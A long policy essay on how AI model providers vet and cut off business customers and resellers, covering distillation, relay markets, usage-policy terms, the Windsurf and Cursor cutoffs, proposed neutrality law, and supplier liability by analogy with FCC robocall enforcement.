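Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until that September. The list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open models, which anyone can download and query without an account. These oddities cast doubt on parts of the lists more than on the general finding, which matches what Anthropic reported in February.

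The agencies recommended three immediate actions. Model providers should look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum. They should also subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. Companies should compare activity across model providers, cloud hosts and aggregators.

The last recommendation addresses a weakness that identity checks cannot fix, because a distiller could show valid documents to every company it used. The companies would have to compare payment details, internet addresses or prompts to discover that three moderately busy customers of different companies were the same distiller.

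Telephone companies already answer questions about one another's traffic when the Industry Traceback Group traces a single illegal call that somebody has complained about. AI companies would need a similar system to find distillation, but their search would have to begin before anyone knew which customers were involved, so they would be giving competitors information about many honest customers. They could reduce this problem by sharing only a few details about accounts that one of them already had good reason to suspect.

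A provider that alters answers to suspected distillers also risks giving an honest business worse answers without telling it. An aggregator's traffic can resemble a distiller's because the aggregator pools many customers' requests and may hide their identities for good privacy reasons, as OpenRouter does when it replaces a user's identifying code with its own. The homework company could appeal against a suspension, but if its tutor started making mistakes in chemistry, it might never find out why.

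### The order that required Anthropic to know nationality

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on national-security grounds. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported on 13 June.

The usual checks were of little help because they don't establish nationality. An internet address gives only a rough location, so relying on it would misclassify a French student in Boston or an American on holiday in Paris. A company's registration number doesn't show its employees' nationalities. Even the IDs that some people had shown Anthropic might not have settled the matter, because it accepts driving licences, which often don't show nationality.

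Resale made the task even harder. If Anthropic had somehow checked every account holder by the weekend, it would have learned only the nationality of the person who set up the homework company's account. The company would then have had to ask 200,000 pupils for their passports, and every other wrapper company that used the model would have had to check its own users. Any reseller that could not do this would have had to stop offering Fable 5.

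A restriction on named companies is far easier to apply. When the FCC barred three Chinese carriers in November from getting US phone numbers directly, it already knew who they were. The June order depended on a fact about each user that nobody had collected, so a partial restriction became a complete one.

Critics attacked the order on other grounds. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, said it would probably persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to go home, and would make investors wonder whether those companies were safe investments. Girnus, another critic quoted by Fortune, pointed out that earlier attempts to limit software exports had mostly failed, including the restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s.

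Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, less than three weeks after the shutdown began. It announced at the same time that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to propose a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The scale deals with what a person can make the model do, regardless of who the person is. Later versions of Mythos are now available through the Cyber Verification Program, whose published criteria cover identity, occupation and security practices but not nationality. Anthropic's regional limits still apply.

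### Proposals to make identification a legal duty

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure, such as servers and storage. They would have to find out which customers were foreign and verify those customers' identities, collecting names, addresses, payment details, contact details and internet addresses. They would also have to report foreign customers who used rented computers to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

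Under the draft, an American cloud company would have to make sure that each of its foreign resellers also ran an identification programme, and stop doing business with any that did not. The resellers would check customers, so the cloud company would not have to examine every document itself, but it would be responsible for the resellers' systems and so have a reason to avoid careless ones. The FCC's know-your-upstream-provider rule takes the same approach, though it concerns illegal traffic more than identity documents.

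The draft probably would not have covered the sale of access to a finished model. It defined the service as one on which customers can run software they choose, and an API customer can only send requests to software that the model provider runs. But the draft might have applied to relays indirectly, through the companies that hosted them. The 304 relays that Team Cymru examined ran on servers rented from a few hosting companies in the US. Under the draft, those companies would have had to identify the foreigners renting the servers, and could have told investigators who ran a relay even if nobody knew who used it.

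The Commerce Department took comments on the draft until April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. The duty to report the training of AI models rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identification duties rest mainly on a January 2021 order, which that revocation did not affect, so the department could presumably still finalise them.

Congress has considered a related change. US export law developed around goods and technology that cross a border, but a foreign company can rent an advanced chip in an American data centre without ever taking delivery of it. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control this kind of remote use. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early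 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would give the government a new power but wouldn't provide companies with a way to comply. To refuse foreign customers, a cloud company must know which customers are foreign, and if a customer is a reseller, the cloud company must also know about the reseller's customers. The Commerce Department's draft at least specifies who would collect this information. Without a similar provision, a broad order under the new law could produce the same result as in June.

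Dagher, Xiao and Feldman focus on the unauthorised sellers and argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue them. This approach would avoid collecting documents from honest users. Enforcement would be difficult against a seller in Beijing, but easier against the hosting companies and account suppliers in other countries that sellers rely on.

A duty to vet could also cover only customers who want a model's riskiest abilities, instead of every customer in the resale chain. Those customers would have to identify themselves wherever they bought access, while wrapper companies could go on answering ordinary requests from people they know only by email address. Anthropic's enrolment links already do roughly this for cyber work. The homework company's pupils could ask about algebra without proving who they are, but a pupil who wanted help attacking a computer network would have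 to apply to Anthropic and would presumably be turned down.

### Whether stricter checks send people to relays

One objection to customer checks is that people who cannot or will not pass them will buy from a relay. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the relay market the natural result of American bans on China. This argument has some merit, because when a model provider refuses to serve a whole country, even honest residents have no authorised way to buy.

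Tighter controls have not closed the market. According to ASIS International, a committee of the House of Representatives found that American AI companies restricted access further after DeepSeek's distillation, but Chinese users and firms kept getting in through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad. This doesn't establish that the tighter controls made relays more popular, which would require knowing how many people used relays before and after.

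Relays offer low prices as well as access. The LessWrong writer found well-regarded relays selling Claude Opus 4.8 for $7.50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Willison also reports large discounts on the official price. Someone who uses a relay because it is cheap would have a reason to stay even if Anthropic dropped its identity checks and started selling in China. Model providers could do more about these customers by catching the fraud that pays for the discounts.

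Whether an identity check does more good than harm depends on which users it drives away. Suppose the homework company demanded a passport from everyone. Perhaps ten of its twenty misusers would give up, and the other ten would move to a relay, along with 2,000 pupils who had no passport or did not want to show it. Misuse would fall, but the model provider could no longer see what remained, because the relay would mix those ten people's requests with many others'. Before the move, the provider could have blocked each of them by their code.

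If the company required identification only for a few dangerous capabilities, hardly any pupils would leave. Misusers who went to a relay would also gain little unless the relay had a vetted account, because otherwise it would be selling them the same ordinary access they had before. The objection applies much more strongly to restrictions on whole countries, because they turn away everyone who lives there.

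Identity checks also reduce the privacy of the people who pass them. Anthropic decides how its customers' verification data may be used and how long to keep it, while Persona holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's system, for example to consider an appeal, but says it does not copy the images or use them to train models. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* points out that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy also lists templates of facial geometry, which the law in Illinois and some other places treats as biometric data. If this data is stolen, customers cannot change it as they would a password.

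If every reseller had to make its own checks, a pupil who used five AI products might have to give five companies a copy of the same passport, and the smallest company would probably protect it least well. A single specialist could check the passport once and tell each company only that the pupil had passed, but it would then hold copies of many people's passports in one place. It would also know which products each person had signed up for, unless its system prevented that.

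Some people would fail an identity check through no fault of their own. OpenAI does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or expired documents, its staff cannot overturn a result, and it does not give detailed reasons. This is an inconvenience at work for a security researcher, but a universal check could leave a 13-year-old whose family has no current passport without an AI tutor.

Relays spare their customers these checks, such as showing a passport, but offer them little privacy. Every prompt passes through the server of a relay operator who may be anonymous, and the latest version of the most widely used relay program includes a tool for auditing prompts. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about leaks and illicit trading of data by relays that sell foreign models (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

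## Usage policies and the power to cut off a customer

The pupils who use the homework service sign no contract with the model provider, so the provider can set rules for them only through its contract with the homework company. In that contract, the homework company agrees to follow the provider's usage policy and to take responsibility for its users. A flow-down clause is a term that requires a reseller to impose its supplier's rules on its own customers. A relay ignores such terms, but an honest wrapper company has to design its product to comply with them and can lose its supplier if it breaks them.

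### What three providers require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid uses such as developing weapons, sexually exploiting children and committing fraud. They differ more in what they ask of businesses that build products. The competition clauses and Anthropic's resale clause in the table come from Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (March 2026). Most of the other terms are as the companies published them in late 2025.

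| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for under-18s | Allowed, but they may not expose minors to content unsuitable for their age | Allowed with extra safeguards, such as age checks and content filters | Not allowed |
| High-stakes uses | A human must review automated decisions in areas such as credit, housing and employment | A qualified professional must review consumer-facing advice in areas such as law and medicine, and the business must disclose that it uses AI | A human must supervise automated decisions in similar areas |
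| End users' conduct | The customer is responsible for it | The customer's users must follow Anthropic's policy | The customer must require its users to follow the law and Google's terms |
| Resale | The customer may build the models into its product but may not sell its API keys | Only with Anthropic's express approval | The customer may not offer a product that works much like the API itself |
| Competition | No using answers to develop competing models | No building "a competing product or service" | No developing competing models |
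| Inspection | OpenAI may ask about planned uses when it verifies an organisation | The customer must cooperate with reasonable requests about its identity and use | Google may monitor use and examine the customer's application |
| Suspension | Usually a seven-day warning for repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5 | On a reasonable belief that the customer broke the rules, with an effort to give notice | On a reasonable belief that the customer broke the terms, without notice |

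Under these terms, the homework company could not use the Gemini API because its users are children. Anthropic would accept the company if it added extra safeguards, and OpenAI would mainly require it to keep unsuitable material away from pupils. A business that finds one provider's rules too strict can therefore take the same product to another.

The resale clauses are open to interpretation because many products fall between a tutoring app, which adds something to the model, and an aggregator, which adds very little. One example is a general chat app with its own logo and a few saved prompts. Aggregators such as OpenRouter presumably have separate agreements with the model providers.

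A suspended business can ask the provider to reconsider, or bring a claim under the contract. It has no regulator to appeal to.

### Which duties a provider can check

A model provider can check compliance with some of these duties from its own traffic. Its classifiers may detect that the homework company's users keep asking for malware. The provider could also look for words like "pupil" or "toy" in the instructions that arrive with each request, then ask the business about its safeguards.

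A provider cannot tell from its traffic whether a customer is meeting other duties. Suppose a company sells legal letters drafted by Claude and promises that a lawyer reads each one before it goes out. Anthropic receives the same request and returns the same draft whether or not the lawyer reads it. To check, Anthropic would have to ask the company for records, which a dishonest company could invent.

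Disclosure and age limits are easier to check, though the provider can't do it from its own servers. An employee can sign up as an ordinary customer and see whether the product discloses that it is software, and whether its age check is just a box that a child could tick. This costs little per product, but a provider with many thousands of business customers would still have to choose which products to try. Toys for young children would be a sensible place to start.

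### The teddy bear that OpenAI cut off

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of toys with built-in chatbots. One of the toys, a teddy bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told the testers where to find knives and how to light a match, and discussed sexual practices in detail.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which forbid endangering or sexualising minors. FoloToy took its products off sale and announced a safety audit. The bear was on sale again before the end of the month, and FoloToy said it had spent a week reviewing and strengthening its safeguards. According to press reports, the relaunched bear offered newer OpenAI models, so OpenAI had apparently restored access. Neither company seems to have published the conditions for restoring it.

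OpenAI's servers had processed Kumma's conversations, but people who bought the toy and talked to it found the fault. One likely reason is that an explanation of how to light a match contains nothing a general-purpose classifier should flag. The explanation is harmless for an adult with a gas stove but dangerous for a four-year-old, so a check has to account for the product as well as the words.

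The suspension came quickly once the results were public, and it stopped sales of the bear. But a week is a short time to make a chatbot safe for small children, and without published conditions, parents had only FoloToy's word that the bear had improved. The consumer group had described what went wrong in its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. OpenAI could have made passing those tests a condition of access and published the result.

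### How the FCC cuts off a telephone company

OpenAI could stop FoloToy from using OpenAI's models, but FoloToy could still put another company's model in the bear. The FCC, by contrast, can order every US carrier to refuse a company's calls.

The FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) sets out the procedure in the case of SK Teleco, which other carriers had kept serving after repeated tracebacks. Early in 2025, SK Teleco put at least 13 illegal recorded calls on the network. In each, a voice claiming to be "Mary" or "Kimberly" from Walmart described a $919.45 order for a PlayStation 5 and told the listener to press 1 to cancel. Operators then tried to get personal details, such as Social Security numbers, from people who responded. That spring, SK Teleco also failed to answer 16 traceback requests.

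The FCC's Enforcement Bureau then took three steps:

1. **A notice.** On 2 December 2025 the bureau identified the calls and gave SK Teleco 14 days to investigate, block similar traffic, answer the 16 requests and report back. It warned that other carriers could start blocking the company's traffic if it had not dealt with the problem within 48 hours.
2. **An initial order.** SK Teleco replied that it had dropped the customer responsible, and that its email system had sent the traceback requests to the junk folder. It said that it had answered all 16 or was doing so. The bureau asked the Industry Traceback Group, which had received no such answers. On 20 April 2026 the bureau gave SK Teleco another 14 days to explain why carriers should not cut it off. The company signed for the letter and did not respond.
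3. **A final order.** On 12 June 2026 the bureau ordered every carrier that took calls directly from SK Teleco to block all of its traffic after 30 days. Carriers that told the FCC why could begin sooner.

The bureau also removed SK Teleco from the Robocall Mitigation Database. This had a faster effect because carriers then had only two business days to stop accepting its calls. SK Teleco cannot file again unless two FCC bureaus agree.

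The eight companies that the FCC blocked in November 2026 had also ignored traceback requests. Carriers had two days from 13 November to stop taking their traffic, according to Telecompaper. That deadline matches the one for removal from the database, so the FCC probably used the faster route. Such removals are common. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reports that the FCC counts more than 1,400 companies removed since January 2025, though most were removed in a single sweep over deficient filings.

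The FCC's procedure is slow. Six months passed between the notice to SK Teleco and the final order, and by then the calls were more than a year old. But the company learned exactly which calls the FCC objected to and had two chances to answer. The FCC publishes its decision and the reasons for it, and a company can ask the commissioners, and then a court, to review the decision.

Failing to answer a traceback request is also much easier to prove than knowingly helping a fraudster. A model provider could apply a similar test to its resellers. If the homework company received a warning about a user's code and did nothing for a week, the provider would have a reason to act regardless of how well its classifiers work. AWS already reserves the right to suspend customers who do not answer its questions about suspected abuse.

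### When the supplier is also a competitor

Model providers often sell their own products, some of which compete with their customers' products, so a provider could gain business by cutting off a customer. The FCC has no such incentive when it shuts down a carrier, because it sells no telephone service. Brookings cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost 90% of the business market for models at the end of 2025. All three also sell applications. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, competes with Cursor, whose maker became one of Anthropic's best customers. Other companies were already building legal and financial tools on Claude when Anthropic added its own in February 2026.

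Brookings argues that every major provider has a policy that lets it disconnect competing application developers. The clauses it quotes from Google and OpenAI are narrower, mentioning only competing models. Anthropic's clause covers any competing product or service. Read literally, it could forbid a previously acceptable legal research tool once Anthropic began selling one.

Windsurf, another programming tool, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes the sequence of events. OpenAI had begun talks to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, and in early May the press reported that the two had reached a deal. Less than a month later, before either company had announced anything, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice of the cutoff. An Anthropic spokesperson spoke of saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and its chief science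 officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf lost some of its users as a result, and OpenAI never completed the purchase.

Anthropic did not present this as a safety measure. OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor is harder to classify because the company cited trust, safety and past breaches of contract together.

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would end its contract with Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk has admitted under oath that the AI developer xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies are now part of SpaceX.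 OpenAI added that it normally relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure they use its models safely at scale. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but withheld its next model, Astra, from the start.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were discussing the matter. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an Anthropic co-founder said within hours that Anthropic would add computing power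 to support Claude in Cursor.

OpenAI's worry about distillation is plausible because Cursor produces a steady stream of model answers to difficult programming problems, and its owner trains a competing model, Grok. But IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. IDC also expects the withdrawal to help Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool, by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models.

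The details of the decision do not show which motive mattered more. Withholding Astra while continuing to supply older models for 76 days makes sense whether OpenAI mainly feared that SpaceX would copy its newest work or wanted programmers keen to try Astra to switch to Codex. Programmers can still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor with their own API keys. IDC thinks this could make it easier for OpenAI to trace misuse to a particular customer, which somewhat supports OpenAI's account.

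Anthropic's choices look inconsistent if its only concern is keeping Claude out of competitors' hands. It cut off Windsurf over a reported sale to one AI developer, and in January 2026 it blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor. Yet it increased its support for Cursor after Cursor's completed sale to another AI developer. IDC suggests that Anthropic now values its access to SpaceX's computing power more than it fears the competition.

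A business that loses one AI provider can usually find another, at least for now. This means providers have less power over their customers than it might appear, but it also weakens safety enforcement. If OpenAI suspends a careless toymaker, the toymaker can try Anthropic, or download an open model and run it without a provider monitoring its use. Brookings presents low-cost Chinese open models as a way around an American blockade, and a business with unsafe products could also use them to get around a suspension.

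### The case for a duty to serve

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to forbid model providers from discriminating unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers, including the providers' own products. They take the main wording from section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which applies to telephone carriers. Their draft bill covers prices, speed, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can use. Providers could still charge more for faster service, but would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

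Ramzanali and Rajan's main argument for neutrality is that it would encourage innovation in applications. A provider that owns or has invested in some applications has a financial reason to favour them over rivals built on the same model. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models. Competition between providers offers some protection, but Ramzanali and Rajan worry that even a temporary lead could let one provider squeeze the businesses that depend on its model.

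Existing US competition law probably would not help. Brookings notes that refusing to deal with a competitor is not necessarily illegal, even for a monopoly, and considers a new law unlikely in the current political climate. The Federal Trade Commission could try to make a rule under its existing powers, but Ramzanali and Rajan expect that companies would challenge it in court.

One objection to a duty to serve is that it would make providers hesitate to suspend dangerous customers. Misuse detection produces suspicions more often than proof. If the homework company's traffic suggested that someone was working on a biological weapon, the provider would want to act immediately, but it might wait for better evidence if it could have to defend the suspension in court years later. Defending it could also require revealing how the provider's classifiers work, which would help others evade them.

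The draft bill would also affect programmes that deliberately treat customers differently. Anthropic limits one tier of its cyber programme to 75 approved users, so it may refuse a 76th applicant who is equally qualified. Because the bill covers the versions of a model that each customer can use, Anthropic would need to show that the limit was reasonable. It probably could, but a rejected security firm would have grounds to sue.

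Ramzanali and Rajan anticipate part of the objection. They say a neutrality rule should have exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, and their bill would not require a provider to serve companies under a foreign adversary's control. A provider could also treat a customer that ignores safety rules differently from one that follows them without breaking the general rule, because the two customers' situations differ.

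The safety exception should be reworded. The draft lists things that the law does not *require* a provider to do, including to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". The drafters evidently meant that providers may refuse service to prevent misuse, but read literally, the exception only means that providers need not guard against it.

A better neutrality law for AI could borrow from telephone regulation and protect reasonable refusals from liability, as the FCC's pending know-your-upstream-provider proposal would. It would protect a provider that suspended a customer on reasonable evidence of misuse, even if the evidence later turned out to be wrong, but not one that cut off a competitor without such evidence.

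This would not have made the Cursor dispute easy to decide. OpenAI would have argued that a company whose owner has broken earlier contracts is not similarly situated to an independent start-up, and Cursor would have replied that it had broken nothing itself. But someone other than OpenAI would have decided who was right. The Windsurf case seems clearer because Anthropic alleged no misuse, and Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have prevented the cut-off.

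One of the bill's lesser-known provisions could even help safety by forbidding a provider to use private business information from a customer's application to compete with that application. The homework company might reasonably hesitate to send Anthropic the country and account age of every user if Anthropic could use the data to plan a tutoring product. The ban would give the company less reason to withhold information that helps detect misuse.

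### How much notice, and who hears the appeal

The notice that companies have received bears little relation to the danger they posed.

| Case | Main reason given | Notice | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated high-risk GPT-5 traffic | Suspected dangerous requests | Usually seven days | OpenAI |
| Windsurf | Capacity, and its reported sale to OpenAI | Five days | Anthropic |
| Cursor | Distrust of its new owner | 76 days, but no new models | OpenAI |
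| SK Teleco | Inadequate response to the FCC's notice about illegal calls | Six months of procedure, then two business days | FCC |

Windsurf was not accused of wrongdoing, but it had less time before being cut off than a customer whose traffic repeatedly looks dangerous. Cursor had longer because OpenAI chose to give the maximum notice allowed by its contract with Cursor.

It would make more sense for the amount of notice to depend on the reason for the cut-off. If a provider suspects serious misuse or a stolen key, it should be able to act at once and explain afterwards. It should also block as little as possible, which means blocking only individual users when the customer sends codes that identify them. An employee who had no part in the decision could review it within a few days.

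The provider should also be able to suspend access immediately for an unsafe product such as the teddy bear, but it should state what the product did wrong and what test it must pass to regain access. Publishing both would let outsiders check the repair and other toymakers learn from it.

A provider that ends service because the customer has a new owner, or because the two now compete, faces no comparable emergency. It could give two or three months' notice and written reasons. If it fears the customer will copy its newest model, it can withhold that model in the meantime, as OpenAI did with Astra. An independent arbitrator could hear the customer's objection and order the provider to keep the existing service running until the case is over.

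When a provider cuts off a customer over misuse, a detailed explanation can teach a misuser what to avoid. The provider could tell the customer the type of misuse, the dates and the user codes involved, and show the underlying evidence only to whoever reviews the decision. An honest wrapper company could use these details to find the account responsible. A relay would learn which of its customers the provider had noticed, but not how the provider noticed them.

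Some cases would still be mixed, and a provider that wanted to avoid the long notice period could describe a commercial decision as a safety measure. To discourage this, the arbitrator could hear those appeals first and award compensation if the safety claim had no reasonable basis. The award would have to be large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue, but a provider should owe nothing for a reasonable mistake, so that it is not deterred from acting on honest suspicion.

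Since September 2025, European law has let cloud customers switch suppliers on two months' notice and move their data within another 30 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). No authority has ruled on whether API access to a model counts as a cloud service under these rules. Even if it does, the rules don't protect a customer whose supplier ends the service. If suppliers also had to give two months' notice, except in cases of suspected misuse, a company in Windsurf's position would have about 60 days to find another model instead of five.

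## When a supplier is legally liable for its customer's misuse

Cutting off a customer can prevent further misuse, but it doesn't compensate people already harmed. Suppose one of the homework company's twenty misusers gets the tutor to write an email that seems to come from a bank, and a pensioner who receives it loses $10,000. The fraudster owes her the money, but she may never find him, and the homework company may have little to pay her with. She might instead sue the model provider, which is rich and whose model wrote the email. Her chances of winning depend largely on what she has to prove about the provider's conduct.

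### Six standards of liability

The standards in this table run from the most lenient towards suppliers to the strictest.

| Standard | When the supplier is liable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Never, for the claims that the immunity covers | Section 230, for what other people post online |
| Intent | It meant customers to use its service for the wrongdoing | Contributory copyright infringement after *Cox v. Sony* |
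| Actual knowledge | It knew of the wrongdoing and went on helping | The FCC's 1992 test for carriers that transmit junk faxes |
| Conscious avoidance | It knew, or strongly suspected and took steps not to find out | The Federal Trade Commission's ban on assisting illegal telemarketers |
| Negligence | It took less care than a reasonable company would, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Ordinary accident law |
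| Liability without fault | It did the forbidden thing or supplied a defective product, however careful it was | The FCC's ban on taking calls from companies missing from its robocall database |

Under an intent standard, the pensioner would have to show that the provider promoted its model to fraudsters or sold a version that was useful for little except fraud. To prove actual knowledge, she would need evidence such as an earlier warning about this user's code that the provider had ignored. Conscious avoidance would cover a provider that strongly suspected fraud in the homework company's traffic and switched off its fraud classifier for that account to avoid confirming it.

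In a negligence case, the two sides would argue over whether a reasonable provider would have caught the email, and whether catching it would have prevented her loss. The provider could not avoid liability by showing that nobody had predicted this particular trick, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). Under liability without fault, the provider's precautions would be irrelevant, though in a product case she would still have to prove that the model was defective.

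### How telephone law uses these standards

Telephone companies have traditionally been nearly immune from liability for what their customers say. In the early 1970s, a New York subscriber used leased equipment to play callers recorded messages attacking a bishop. The bishop complained, but the phone company left the lines connected. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), New York's highest court held that the company had not published the messages and was not liable for defamation.

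The FCC's test for junk faxes is a little stricter. A carrier is liable if it is highly involved in sending them, or if it has actual notice of illegal use and fails to take steps against it. Without such notice, a carrier usually doesn't have to act.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, goes further. Its Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids anyone from giving "substantial assistance or support" to a telemarketer if they know, or consciously avoid knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking certain parts of the rule. The FTC has no authority over common carriers acting as carriers, but it has used the rule against internet-telephony companies. In 2020, Globex Telecom and its associates agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle the first such case.

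In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court defined deliberate ignorance as believing there is a high probability that a fact exists and taking deliberate action to avoid learning it. A model provider that offers zero data retention to protect hospital records is not deliberately ignorant of fraud, but one that suspects an account is a relay and tells its staff not to investigate probably is.

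The FCC has also moved towards the stricter end of the scale. In February 2025 it proposed a penalty of nearly $4.5 million against the voice company Telnyx for checking its customers inadequately. The law firm Wiley described the case as the first of its kind in its alert *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025). A dispute about whether checks were good enough resembles a negligence case, because both depend on what a careful company would have done.

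The Voxbeam case, which the FCC announced in April 2026, involves nearly the same penalty but a stricter standard. Voxbeam, a wholesale carrier in Florida, had a Czech customer, Axfone, that had sent no calls since November 2018. Axfone started again on 31 March 2025, and in three days Voxbeam passed 60,873 of Axfone's calls into the US, many of them displaying the numbers of large American banks. Axfone had never been in the Robocall Mitigation Database, and Voxbeam had not checked.

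The FCC's ban on taking calls from unlisted companies applies to Voxbeam whether or not it knew about the fraud or should have suspected it. The penalty statute requires a violation to be willful or repeated, but a company acts willfully if it intends to do the act, even if it does not know that the act breaks a rule.

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) reduced Voxbeam's penalty by 20% because the company had blocked Axfone within a day of the first traceback request. The base penalty was $2,500 for each of the 2,250 calls that staff had verified, or $5.625 million in total, and the reduction brought it to $4.5 million. The same base penalty on all 60,873 calls would have been about $152 million.

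This strict rule is fairer than it may sound, because Voxbeam could have complied by looking up one name in a public list. A model provider cannot be as sure that none of its customers' users is a fraudster. If it were strictly liable for every fraudulent email, it could take every reasonable precaution and still have to pay. A rule against serving resellers missing from an official register would be closer to the one Voxbeam faced, if AI had such a register.

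An FCC penalty also goes to the US Treasury, so if Voxbeam pays, people who lost money to callers posing as their banks will receive none of it. To recover any money, the pensioner would likewise need a right to sue, or a regulator with the power to order refunds.

### What the Supreme Court decided about internet providers

In *Cox v. Sony*, Sony and other music companies sued the internet provider Cox over copyright infringement on its network. A firm they had hired to find people sharing songs illegally sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years, each identifying a connection that somebody had used to infringe. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that had come to its attention. A jury awarded the music companies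 $1 billion.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe, and "mere knowledge" that they will do so is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that its service has no commercially significant lawful use.

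The U.S. Supreme Court made copyright law more lenient toward companies whose customers infringe. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seemingly rejected an older test, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. She would have left room for claims that a provider had aided and abetted infringement. She thought such a claim failed here because Cox knew which connection had been used to infringe but not who had used it. She gave the example of smaller regional internet companies that buy service from Cox and resell it to thousands of customers. Cox does not control those companies and cannot tell which of their customers is infringing.

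If the homework company sends its model provider no user codes, it is in much the same position as a regional internet company, which is also a reseller. If it does send codes, the provider knows which account is responsible. The provider also handles the request itself and can refuse it, whereas the Court stressed that internet providers cannot directly control how people use their connections. Sotomayor's reasons for excusing Cox therefore apply less well to a model provider.

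The majority's rule in *Cox* might still help a model provider. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects lawyers to cite the case in disputes about "errant AI actors". But the ruling interprets copyright law and concerns when a company is liable for another person's wrong. The pensioner could argue instead that the provider itself was negligent because it released a model that writes convincing bank frauds on request. *Cox* does not settle whether that claim would succeed.

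### The cloned Biden voice

A January 2024 robocall in New Hampshire shows how several standards can apply to one chain of companies. Two days before the state's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters heard a voice that sounded like President Biden's telling them to "save your vote for the November election".

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he sent it to an acquaintance, who made the recording with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. For the caller ID, Kramer chose the phone number of a former state party chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name. He later explained that people are more likely to answer a local call.

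Kramer hired a calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, and gave it the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and the number to display on caller ID. With his permission, the firm added a sentence telling people to call that number if they wanted no more calls. It used equipment from Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, the two companies had started 9,581 calls.

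Life was a customer of the carrier Lingo Telecom, which put 3,978 of the calls on the public network. Lingo signed every one with an A, the highest attestation, although neither Life nor Kramer had the right to use the number. Lingo first told the FCC that the A attestations were inadvertent and came from its switch. It later said it had followed its own policy, under which Life had signed a one-page form in July 2021 promising to identify its customers and verify their numbers.

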